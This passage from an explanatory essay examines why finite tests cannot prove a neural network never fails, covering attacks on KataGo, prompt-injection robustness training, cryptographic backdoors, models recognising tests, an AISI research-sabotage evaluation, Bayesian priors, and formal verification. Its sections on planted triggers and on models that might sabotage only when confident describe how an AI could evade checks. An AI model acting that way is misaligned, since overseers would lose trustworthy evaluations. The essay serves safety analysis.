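Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it defeats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. People had played against KataGo and used it to analyze games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Those games were in effect a long test on inputs from ordinary play, where such positions rarely come up.

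One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions of this kind. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new version at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that version, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

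Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses against adversaries that had trained on the defended programs. At 65,536 visits per move, the adversaries had these win rates:

| Defense | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| More training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | 42% |
| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

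The defenses helped. After the nine rounds, the program could beat all the earlier adversaries, and a separately trained adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. Human players find these variations no harder to deal with than the original, whereas what the programs learned about one variation did not carry over smoothly to the next.

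Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect it completely. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defense over their nine rounds. The experiments show that a program can beat every attack it was trained against and still lose to a new one, but they leave open whether a robust Go program is possible.

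More recent work trains language models against attackers that learn, with large but incomplete gains. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking model and a defending model against each other, which reduced the success rates of four kinds of automated attack from 45–62% against the original model to 7–25%. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model reads, rose fairly steadily on tests kept separate from the training. Learned attackers produced the most robust defenders, but some training methods led the attackers to settle on a narrow class of attacks, which probably gives a defender less to learn from.

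Outside language models, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies systems in which several agents act in a shared environment. Retraining the attacked agents to make them robust relied on knowing in advance how many hostile agents there would be. When that number changed and the hostile agents retrained too, the attacked agents' robustness collapsed.

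A success rate of 7% is still high for an attacker who can try many requests and needs only one to work. Even if a search found nothing, that result would depend on how good the search was. The rule of three would not give a bound on what other attackers will find, because nobody can randomly sample future attackers.

### Triggers that random tests would miss

A *trigger* is a feature of the input that switches a network into behavior it does not otherwise show. Srivastava's theorem about triggers describes how badly any analysis of random tests can go wrong. It compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on trigger inputs, and uses four quantities:

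- ε is the probability that a random test input contains the trigger.
- δ is the probability that a deployment input contains it.
- L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it.
- m is the number of random tests.

Suppose a tester uses the m results to estimate the average harm in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, its expected error is at least

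(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for at least one of the two models. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test contains the trigger, and the results then fit both models equally well. The models' true harm levels differ by at least δL, so any single estimate must be wrong by at least half of that for one of them. The remaining factor of one half comes from averaging over the two models in the proof.

Suppose a trigger appears in one test input in a million but in half of deployment inputs, and always causes full harm (ε = 10^-6, δ = 0.5, L = 1). After 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)^m is still 0.905, so the theorem's lower bound on the expected error is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. If the models do no harm without the trigger, the true harm is 0 for one and 0.5 for the other. This bound is loose, since a direct calculation shows that even the best estimate would have an expected error of about 0.24 for one of the two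 models.

The κ bound leads to the same conclusion. The trigger is 500,000 times as likely in deployment as in testing. Multiplying the rule-of-three limit after 100,000 clean tests, 3 × 10^-5, by 500,000 gives 15, which is above 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any failure rate. The theorem shows that no better analysis of the same tests could solve the problem. More tests could. About three million random tests would include the trigger with 95% probability, and the minimum error in the theorem would fall to 0.006.

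The theorem is much weaker when the tester chooses the inputs. For that case, Srivastava places the triggers at random across the whole input space, so any query the tester picks has probability ε of hitting one. But then deployment inputs also hit a trigger with an average probability of only ε. With the same numbers, the guaranteed error falls from 0.11 to about 2 × 10^-7.

Triggers can be rare for every tester but common in deployment only if somebody in the deployment environment knows which inputs are triggers. Srivastava shows that this is possible with a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two halves, and the model misbehaves only if applying the function to the second half gives the first. The holder of the key can turn any first half into a trigger by computing the matching second half. A tester who has no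 key and cannot compute the function can only guess, but a tester who can compute it can pick any second half and calculate the first. Keeping the function hidden is plausible in a black-box test, but a tester who has the weights might be able to extract it from them.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and the proof of a later theorem still contains an abandoned calculation. The result about random tests has a short proof that does not depend on that theorem. The later theorem covers a tester who probes the model's internal activity for the trigger. Under this theorem, the number of samples needed depends on the probe's accuracy instead of the trigger's rarity. But the theorem assumes that the tester has samples of deployment inputs, and anyone who has those could run the model on them and count the failures.

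In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) study deliberately planted triggers. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company could build in a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The network would still perform well on the bank's test data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that more thorough checks can fail too, under two sets of assumptions.

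One result applies to every classifier, but only to black-box tests, which run the network without inspecting its internals. A company can modify a classifier so that it behaves differently when an input carries a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. No efficient black-box test can find an input on which the modified classifier differs from the honest version. Even a tester who has seen some of the signed inputs cannot construct a new one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and much of internet security already relies on that assumption.

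The other result holds even if the bank receives the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model: ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random units and a related method called random Fourier features. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding a small planted structure in random data. Most cryptographers would probably accept these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

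Finitely many tests do not entail a universal claim, and these theorems also limit what any efficient inspection can find. Suppose honest training produces a classifier that no small change to an input can fool, and a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in it. No efficient check of the finished classifier could then reliably approve the honest version and reject the backdoored one.

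The client could check the training instead, by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company followed the procedure. This works if the company only provides computing power, but is much harder if the client also relies on the company's expertise. Training the delivered network a little further may not help, because a company can build the signature backdoor to survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the client knows roughly how large the changes that trigger it may be.

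Like Srivastava's basic construction, all of these results show what is possible but not how likely it is. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues require a dishonest trainer, so a developer who trained the network and trusts everyone involved has good reason to think a planted backdoor is unlikely. That reason comes from knowing how the network was trained, and a clean test result adds almost nothing to it.

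### When a model can tell tests from real use

A trigger can be any sign that distinguishes real use from a test, not just a secret code. One example is a company database with years of untidy records, which testers would have replaced with a short imitation. If a model reacted to such a sign, ε would be close to zero and δ close to one, even if nobody had planned it. Researchers therefore measure whether models can recognize tests.

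*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to find out whether models would sabotage research. The scenarios differed in the purpose of the research, the kind of work, how much independence the model had, and whether it faced replacement. None of the tested models could reliably tell records of these simulations from records of real deployment.

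Total variation distance shows how much such a result can support. Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of test and deployment inputs and has to label each one as test or deployment. If the best possible judge is right with probability a, the distance between the two distributions is 2a − 1. An accuracy of 55% therefore gives a distance of 10%, so the failure rate in deployment can exceed the rate in testing by at most 10 percentage points. That bound can rule out a model that behaves well in tests and badly most of the time afterward, but it is far too coarse to support a limit of 3 in 10,000.

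A measured accuracy of 55% also does not show that 55% is the best possible. A model that answers the question badly may still contain information about the difference between tests and deployment that affects its behavior in other ways. And a rare sign of deployment barely changes the accuracy. If one deployment input in 10,000 contains an unmistakable sign, and the rest look exactly like tests, the best possible judge is right 50.005% of the time. Judged by its accuracy, a model that misbehaved only on those rare inputs would seem unable to recognize tests.

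UK AISI found no research sabotage in three Anthropic models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5). But it cautions that sophisticated models might commit sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. It proposes searching actively for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic. These aims probably conflict somewhat, because changing a scenario to provoke failure may also make it less like real use.

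### What a superhuman optimizer would meet

Arguments about the dangers of superhuman AI often assume that the system will encounter inputs on which it fails. One reason to expect this is that it would be a strong *optimizer*, meaning that it compares many options and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose a network scores plans and wildly overrates one in a million. A planner that compares ten random plans will encounter an overrated one about once in 100,000 decisions. A planner that compares ten million will encounter about ten in every decision, and will pick one if its score is inflated enough to beat the best accurate score. The network's failure rate is the same in both cases and nobody is attacking it, but the stronger planner fails almost every time because choosing the highest score favors the plans that the network overrates most.

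The deployment distribution D′ can also differ from D because a system that acts in the world partly determines its own future inputs, while testers have to choose D in advance. If the system devises a new technology or gains control of equipment that no earlier system had, it may enter situations that the tests could not have included. No finite κ then exists, so the tests give no bound on the failure rate.

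Testers may also be unable to judge the outputs. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people cannot reliably review the work of a system smarter than they are, because its mistakes may be too subtle to notice. It adds that the models of its time were still well within what people could check directly. By the rule of three, if reviewers miss 99% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 tests with no reported failures is 3% instead of 0.03%.

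But a strong optimizer selects for a high score, so it favors an input on which the network fails only if the failure raises the score. The planner in the example runs into trouble because overrating a plan raises its score. If the network instead underrated one good plan in a million, the planner would pass over that plan and usually choose another that was almost as good. An optimizer might also settle on familiar methods that score well enough, or its developers might restrict it to options they have tested.

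More optimization can also correct errors. In the Go experiments, the adversary won fewer games when KataGo had more visits per move, because a deeper search lets KataGo detect some of the dangerous positions in time. KataGo is itself a superhuman optimizer in a narrow domain, but its training, equivalent to more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, did not explore the ring positions enough for it to learn how to handle them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing against an identical opponent reduced this exploration. The failures became frequent only when KataGo faced an opponent trained to beat it.

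## How confident can one be in a universal claim without a proof?

Passing tests can be a good reason to believe a universal claim even when it doesn't entail the claim. Scientists have tested every law of physics on finitely many cases, yet most of us rightly believe that all copper conducts electricity, including pieces nobody has tested. It is therefore reasonable to object that we shouldn't ask for more evidence about a neural network than we accept in physics.

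### Induction and universal laws

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies the step from "all observed Fs are G" to "all Fs are G". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* notes that "induction" meant this step until the middle of the twentieth century. Logic cannot justify it, because the next F could fail to be G without contradiction. Past success cannot justify it either, because appealing to past success already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

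In the 1930s, Karl Popper argued that science doesn't need to infer universal laws from observed cases. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove, so scientists should propose laws and try hard to refute them. Popper denied that surviving such attempts makes a law probable. His view leaves unclear why an engineer should rely on a law that has survived.

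The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), tried to calculate how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In the simplest case there are N inputs, each of which passes or fails, and his method treats every number of failures from 0 to N as equally probable before any tests. If s inputs have passed and none has failed, the probability that all N pass is

(s + 1)/(N + 1).

After 10,000 different combinations from the HCAS grid have passed, the probability that all of them pass is about 19%. After 10,000 of the 10^30 six-token prompts have passed, it is about 10^-26. For an infinite set of inputs, it is zero however many tests pass. Carnap also considered giving every record of passes and failures the same probability, as in the earlier counting argument, but rejected this because past results would then never affect predictions.

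Carnap saw nothing wrong with engineers trusting physical laws. He argued that an engineer who calls a law very reliable is betting that her bridge will not be an exception, or perhaps that no bridge built in the next thousand years will be, rather than that the law has no exception anywhere in space and time. He therefore measured a law's reliability by the probability that the next case obeys it. In the simplest case, after s passes and no failures, this probability is (s + 1)/(s + 2), or 99.99% after 10,000 passes, however many inputs remain untested.

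On this reply, we don't need to believe universal laws, but that helps less with a widely used network. By Carnap's formula, after s passes, the chance that the next m inputs all pass is (s + 1)/(s + m + 1). After 10,000 passes, that chance is about 50% for the next 10,000 inputs and about 1% for the next million. His method also gives every untested input the same chance of passing, so it does not apply when an attacker chooses the input.

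A universal claim about an infinite set need not have probability zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* credits Jaakko Hintikka, Theo Kuipers and Ilkka Niiniluoto with ways to avoid this result. Hintikka's approach gives a positive starting probability to hypotheses about which kinds of things exist. In a simplified version, "all inputs pass", "all fail" and "some pass and some fail" each start at one third, and in the mixed case every failure rate is equally probable. After n passes, the probability that all inputs pass is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99.99% for n = 10,000. Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, later proposed a correction to Carnap's method that also gives universal claims a positive probability in infinite domains.

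The same 10,000 passes therefore give the universal claim a probability of zero in one system and 99.99% in another. The difference comes entirely from the *prior*, the probabilities assigned before any tests. Anyone who reports high confidence in a universal claim has to justify their prior on grounds other than the tests.

### "Never" and "very rarely"

Suppose a developer gives a *credence* (a personal probability) of 0.5 to "this network never fails" and 0.5 to "it fails at rate p". After n clean tests on independently drawn inputs, Bayes' rule gives a credence in "never fails" of

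0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − p)^n) = 1/(1 + (1 − p)^n).

This is Kaur's comparison of two failure rates with the lower one set to zero. For 10,000 clean tests, the results are:

| Failure rate p in the alternative | Credence in "never fails" |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.73 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.525 |
| 1 in a million | 0.5025 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.5000025 |

The tests almost rule out that the network fails often, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it never fails or fails very rarely. In the last row, raising the credence to 0.99 would take about 4.6 billion tests without a failure.

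A real developer does not know p, so must spread the other 0.5 over many possible rates. Spreading it evenly between 0 and 1 gives a credence of 0.9999 after 10,000 clean tests. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that an even spread is less cautious than it looks. It implies that a faulty program fails half the time on average. Such a program would almost certainly fail early in testing, so a few passes are enough to make the program look perfect. If the developer gives equal weight to each power of ten between one in a trillion and 1, the same tests raise the credence only to about 0.61.

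Tests would be much more informative if we knew that a network with any failures must have many. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, discuss a program's *testability*, roughly the probability that it fails under test if it contains at least one fault. If the developer knew a lower limit on this probability, they could delete the bottom rows of the table. But Strigini and Povyakalo think that one usually cannot demonstrate such a limit, because it is hard to show by experiment that something rare and never observed is impossible.

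### The probability of perfection

Some researchers who assess safety-critical software treat "it has no faults" and "it rarely fails" as claims that need separate support. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calls software *perfect* if it will never fail in a specific operating environment, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that software is perfect, so the claim is stated as a probability.

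Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, show why the probability that software has no faults matters over a long period of use. Suppose a company sells a million cars, and each makes 300 trips a year for ten years. A critical component then has to work on three billion trips. If it fails on one trip in a billion, the chance of no failures is only 5%. If instead there is a 90% probability that the component has no faults, the chance is at least 90% for any number of trips. An emergency shutdown system that has to act 60 times in 30 years has a 94% chance of no failures even if its failure rate is one in 1,000, so there is less need to claim that it has no faults.

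A claim of perfection also holds for the buyer in the snow, because it does not depend on how often each input occurs.

But a 90% probability of perfection leaves a 10% chance that the program has faults, and gives no indication of how often it would then fail. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect in its guidance system that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. One realistic test would have revealed it. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore combine the prior with test results. If P is the prior probability of perfection and n tests have passed, the chance of no failure on the next m inputs is

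[P + (1 − P)(1 − p)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − p)^n],

where p is the failure rate if the program has faults. They get around not knowing p by using its worst value. A high p is not the worst, because the tests would have exposed it, and a very low p would cause few failures in the future. With a prior of 50% and m = n, the worst rate is about 0.9/n, just low enough to have a good chance of escaping the tests. They prove that no way of spreading the probability over different rates gives a worse prediction than a single rate chosen like this.

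Their formula gives these worst-case chances of no failure after n clean tests:

| Prior probability of perfection | Next n inputs | Next 10n | Next 100n | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% | 50% |
| 1% | 18.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1% |

Testing helps most with predictions about a period no longer than the test. Over much longer periods, the guaranteed chance that a prediction holds falls back to the prior.

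*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that this explains how aircraft software certification works. The strictest level of the relevant standard has 71 objectives, and meeting them mostly involves examining requirements, specifications and code rather than measuring failure rates. An aircraft type may make 10^8 to 10^9 flights, but it enters service after only about a thousand test flights. In the paper's account, the certifier at first needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months of a larger fleet. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and proposes asking certifiers whether the numbers and the reasoning are plausible.

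One observed failure ends this process, because it reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. When a product reputed to be free of design faults fails, engineers normally withdraw and repair it, and the repaired version is a new product that needs a new prior.

The probability of perfection can also help when a simple backup protects a complex system. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby studied systems with two channels that fail dangerously only if both channels do. Channel A does the normal work and is too complex for anyone to expect perfection. Channel B is very simple and only has to bring the system to a safe state. Multiplying the failure rates of two programs is usually wrong, because inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. But whether B is perfect does not depend on the input, so the system's failure rate is at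 most A's failure rate times the probability that B is imperfect. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through a case where both numbers are one in 1,000. Their product is one in a million, to which the assessor adds one in 100,000 for errors that affect both channels, such as misunderstood requirements.

A neural network could serve as channel A wherever a simple program can detect danger and stop the system safely. This is realistic for a machine with an emergency stop, but much less so for a chatbot, because nobody can write a simple program that detects every harmful reply.

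### Where the prior is supposed to come from

Bertolino and Strigini think a probability of perfection above 90% is plausible in two kinds of case. The first is an extremely simple program that people have checked thoroughly, such as a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold. The second is a claim that covers only a specific kind of failure that a formal proof excludes. In other cases, they write, even moderate trust in perfection is very difficult to obtain.

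They want assessors to support the number with statistics. An assessor could ask how many similar programs the company has produced, and how many of those turned out to have no defects. In most cases there are too few similar programs, and nobody has collected the data on them. Strigini and Povyakalo add that the record is uncertain, because a program that has run for years without failing may still have a fault.

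They deal with this by replacing "no faults" with a failure rate very close to zero, which Zhao calls *quasi-perfection*. Zhao points out that perfection and an extremely small failure rate explain long failure-free operation almost equally well. Quasi-perfection may be all a car manufacturer needs, but it is a claim about a rate, so a developer who settles for it has given up the universal claim.

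For a neural network, a prior could come from the design, the training process or an understanding of the network's internals.

A network's design can guarantee some properties. The HCAS networks score five pieces of advice, so no input can make them recommend a sixth. An engineer can also build a network whose output never falls as its input grows, which supplies the premise assumed in the earlier example. These guarantees are small proofs, and they cover properties that are easy to express in terms of the network's structure. Nobody knows how to design an architecture that guarantees a more complex property, such as never helping anyone make a weapon.

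An assessor could base the prior on how many networks trained in the same way, for similar tasks, turned out never to fail. The known record is poor. The HCAS networks needed tables of corrections, and people who searched for failures in the injury classifier and in KataGo found them, both before and after retraining. Each retrained network needs a new prior, but the failures of earlier repaired networks are a reason to set it low.

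Understanding a network's internals would come closest to Dijkstra's remedy. If researchers found that a network adds numbers by a recognizable procedure that treats every digit the same way, a few tests of each step would support a claim about all sums. But they would also have to show that nothing else in the network can change the answer. The hidden unit described earlier, for example, leaves the main procedure intact and outputs zero on every input but one. An explanation complete enough to rule out such a unit would be close to a proof.

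### Bridges, physical laws and trained networks

A load test can support a universal claim about a bridge because engineers know how steel behaves. Bending increases with load, so a bridge that safely carries 40 tonnes will also carry any smaller load of the same kind. This conclusion depends on the engineers having identified the ways the bridge can fail. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940 because it began to twist in a way its designers had not considered.

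Ordinary software lacks this continuity. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach* points out that programs have many points where they switch abruptly between behaviors, so a slight change in how people use one can change its behavior completely. Neural networks are in between. When a network's inputs are continuous, its output changes without jumps but can still change quickly, and a chatbot's inputs are not continuous.

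People who know the mechanisms can also tell which tests to run. Carnap points out that, in testing the law that metals expand when heated, a physicist who heats a hundred pieces from six metals has better evidence than one who heats a hundred pieces of iron. Physicists know to vary the metal because they have good reason to think that its type might matter. Before the attack on KataGo, people had played it in a great variety of games, but nobody knew that large rings of stones mattered.

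Physical laws can fail outside the tested range too. Newton's mechanics passed its tests for two centuries but is wrong near the speed of light. The error grows smoothly with speed and is negligible at the speeds of traffic and wind, so engineers can still safely use Newton's laws to design bridges. A neural network's error can jump suddenly between a tested input and an untested one, and an attacker can deliberately choose inputs where the error is large.

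Another difference favors the network. *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference* (2022) distinguishes doubt about whether data can show that universal laws exist from doubt about whether anyone can identify the true one. Neither doubt applies to a developer who has the weights, because the weights determine exactly what the network computes on every input. The developer knows the law and is unsure only of its consequences, much as a mathematician can define a function exactly without knowing whether it ever reaches zero.

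Even in mathematics, a long run of successes can mislead. A standard formula for the number of primes below x gives too high an answer for every large x that anyone has checked, but mathematicians have proved that it gives too low an answer for some larger x.

The best argument for a high prior is that trained networks are far more regular than they have to be. They usually generalize to new examples, even though they could have memorized the training examples instead. The failures that people find tend to come in families, like the many variations on the ring attack. A failure confined to a single input is easy to construct by hand, but ordinary training may seldom produce one. If so, a network with any failures probably has a great many, and testing that finds none is stronger evidence for "never fails" than the bottom row of the credence table suggests.

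The known failures undercut this argument, because a family of failing inputs can have countless members and still make up a tiny share of the test distribution. The injury classifier, for example, almost never missed an injury in random snippets, yet people could write failing examples within minutes. "It fails very rarely on ordinary inputs" is therefore a realistic hypothesis, and tests can hardly distinguish it from "it never fails". Regularity can also spread errors, since a network that misjudges one ring of stones is likely to misjudge others.

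A high prior seems defensible for a property that the design guarantees, and perhaps for a small network with a narrow task and a good record. It is hard to defend for a general-purpose language model and a broad property such as never giving harmful help. Suppose a developer starts with 1% credence that the model never fails and 99% that it fails once in a billion uses. After 10,000 clean tests, the developer's credence that it never fails will have risen only to about 1.00001%.

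## Proofs that cover every input in a region

A mathematical proof can settle a universal claim that no feasible number of tests could, and it doesn't depend on anyone's prior. *Formal verification* means proving, usually by computer, that a network has a stated property on every input in a stated region. The proof uses the network's weights, which link tested inputs to untested ones, so premise 3 of the argument (that nothing known about the network provides such a link) no longer holds.

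### Interval propagation

Consider a small network with two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each between 0 and 1. It computes h = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and outputs y = 1 − 0.5h. The safety property is that y never falls below 0.5. There are infinitely many inputs, but three steps cover them all:

1. The difference x_1 − x_2 is lowest when x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1, and highest when x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, so it lies between −1 and 1.
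2. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, so h lies between 0 and 1.
3. Therefore y = 1 − 0.5h lies between 0.5 and 1.

This method is called *interval propagation*. In a larger network, a computer works out a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. The calculation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

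The limits are always valid, but they can be much too wide. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(x_1), which is always 0. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation puts the difference between −1 and 1, because it ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x_1. The method therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5, even though it always does. Failing to prove a property this way is no evidence that the network violates it for any input. In a deep network, the excess width can grow from layer to layer until the limits are useless.

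Better methods keep a formula in the inputs instead of just two numbers. Since x_1 is never negative here, ReLU(x_1) equals x_1, and x_1 − x_1 cancels to 0. If a ReLU's input t can have either sign, no single linear formula describes its output, but two linear formulas can bound it. For t between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is at least 0 and at most (t + 1)/2. These bounds are approximate, so the methods that use them can also fail to prove a true claim.

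### Splitting into cases

An exact method considers the two possible states of each ReLU separately. Let y = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), with t between −1 and 1. Interval propagation gives an upper limit of 2 for y. But if t is at least 0, the second term is zero and y = t. If t is below 0, the first term is zero and y = −t. These cases cover every t, and y is at most 1 in both, so the exact upper limit is 1.

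Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and the simplex algorithm can decide whether any input that produces those states violates the property. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of states. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90, so a practical verifier has to avoid checking most of them individually.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends simplex to do this. The algorithm looks for an input that violates the property, and temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input. It repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on each unit's value, which often shows that a ReLU can have only one state. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for these limits to fix the state of all the others.

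Katz and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. They show how to turn a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", a single ReLU can check this clause:

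1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three conditions holds and 0 if none does. A network that adds up the results for n clauses outputs n only when every clause is true, so the claim "the output is always below n" is false exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. The full proof adds units that exclude inputs well away from both 0 and 1. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

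Running the network once on a failing input confirms the failure, but if no input in the region fails, no one knows of a kind of proof of this that is always short and quick to check.

But many large problems are easier than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Half had a failing input and half did not. Four tools got all 100 right, even though trying all 2^100 combinations of 100 variables would have been infeasible.

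### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 networks with five inputs each: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Together, the networks replaced a table of over two gigabytes with less than three megabytes of weights. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even if that many independent encounters produced no failures, they would not rule out a failure rate of 2 in a million.

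Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Networks proved | Networks refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | 0 | 0 |
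| Six properties that each concern one network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing in total. One proof in the last row showed that a network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, a universal claim about infinitely many encounters.

After refuting the property in the second row, the researchers decided that the networks' behavior was acceptable and that the property had been too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which may not be "clear of conflict" even when the other aircraft is far away. The refutation in the last row revealed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

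Verification has become much faster since then. In VNN-COMP 2026, the ten properties made up 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47.

A proof covers only the stated property and region. The ten ACAS Xu properties concern single pieces of advice, but a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move in between. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyzed the full loop of advice and aircraft motion by working backward from unsafe states, and found that the neural network version of the prototype was unsafe. Many correct proofs about the networks therefore did not guarantee a safe system.

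### Rounding the inputs

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) found a simpler way to verify networks like these. They add a first layer that rounds every input to the nearest grid point in the original lookup table. The rest of the network then receives only grid points, so checking each one settles any property of a single output for every input, including those between grid points.

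This covers the inputs between listed values, which the HCAS sweep left unchecked. The table that Jia and Rinard used has the same distances, directions and headings as the HCAS grid, and adds four possible speeds for each aircraft, which makes 860,672 combinations. A single processor core ran their larger network on all of them in 0.87 seconds. For one property involving only 60 grid points, the check took 0.002 seconds, while a verifier that analyzes the network's internal calculations took 171 seconds.

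Testing every grid point can also be more trustworthy than using a more sophisticated verifier. Computers round their results, and many verifiers ignore this or handle it imperfectly. Katz and colleagues say that the arithmetic in their verifier, Reluplex, does not guarantee correct verdicts. An engineer can run the grid tests with the same software and on the same kind of hardware as the aircraft, so the tests include the same rounding errors.

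The guarantee applies to the network with the rounding layer, which behaves differently from the original between grid points. With rounding, the advice can change abruptly halfway between two listed distances. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because looking up the nearest table entry gave effective advice in earlier simulations. They trained two networks of their own because the data behind the original 45 were not public. The better one agreed with the table at 98.54% of the grid points and gave different advice at the remaining 12,600 or so.

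The method works because there are only five inputs. For images it is as impractical as the Lipschitz grids described earlier.

### Neighborhoods and whole domains

Most verification of image networks therefore covers the inputs near one image. A network is *locally robust* at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input within a distance δ of x. If the network mislabels x, it can be locally robust there and still be wrong for every input within that distance.

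Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five points. At one of them, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in any input alters the advice, and found a change of at most 0.05 that does. They also defined *global* robustness, which requires any two inputs within δ of each other, anywhere in the domain, to get nearly the same scores. To check this, a verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once over the whole domain, which they managed only for small networks.

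Results from VNN-COMP 2026 illustrate how the size of the network trades off against the size of the region. The table gives the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting:

| Task | Parameters | Region of each claim | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | All states within fixed limits (2–6 inputs) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
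| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Part of the domain (5 inputs) | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image (3,072 inputs) | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 (larger photographs) | 138 million | Small changes to one image (150,528 inputs) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

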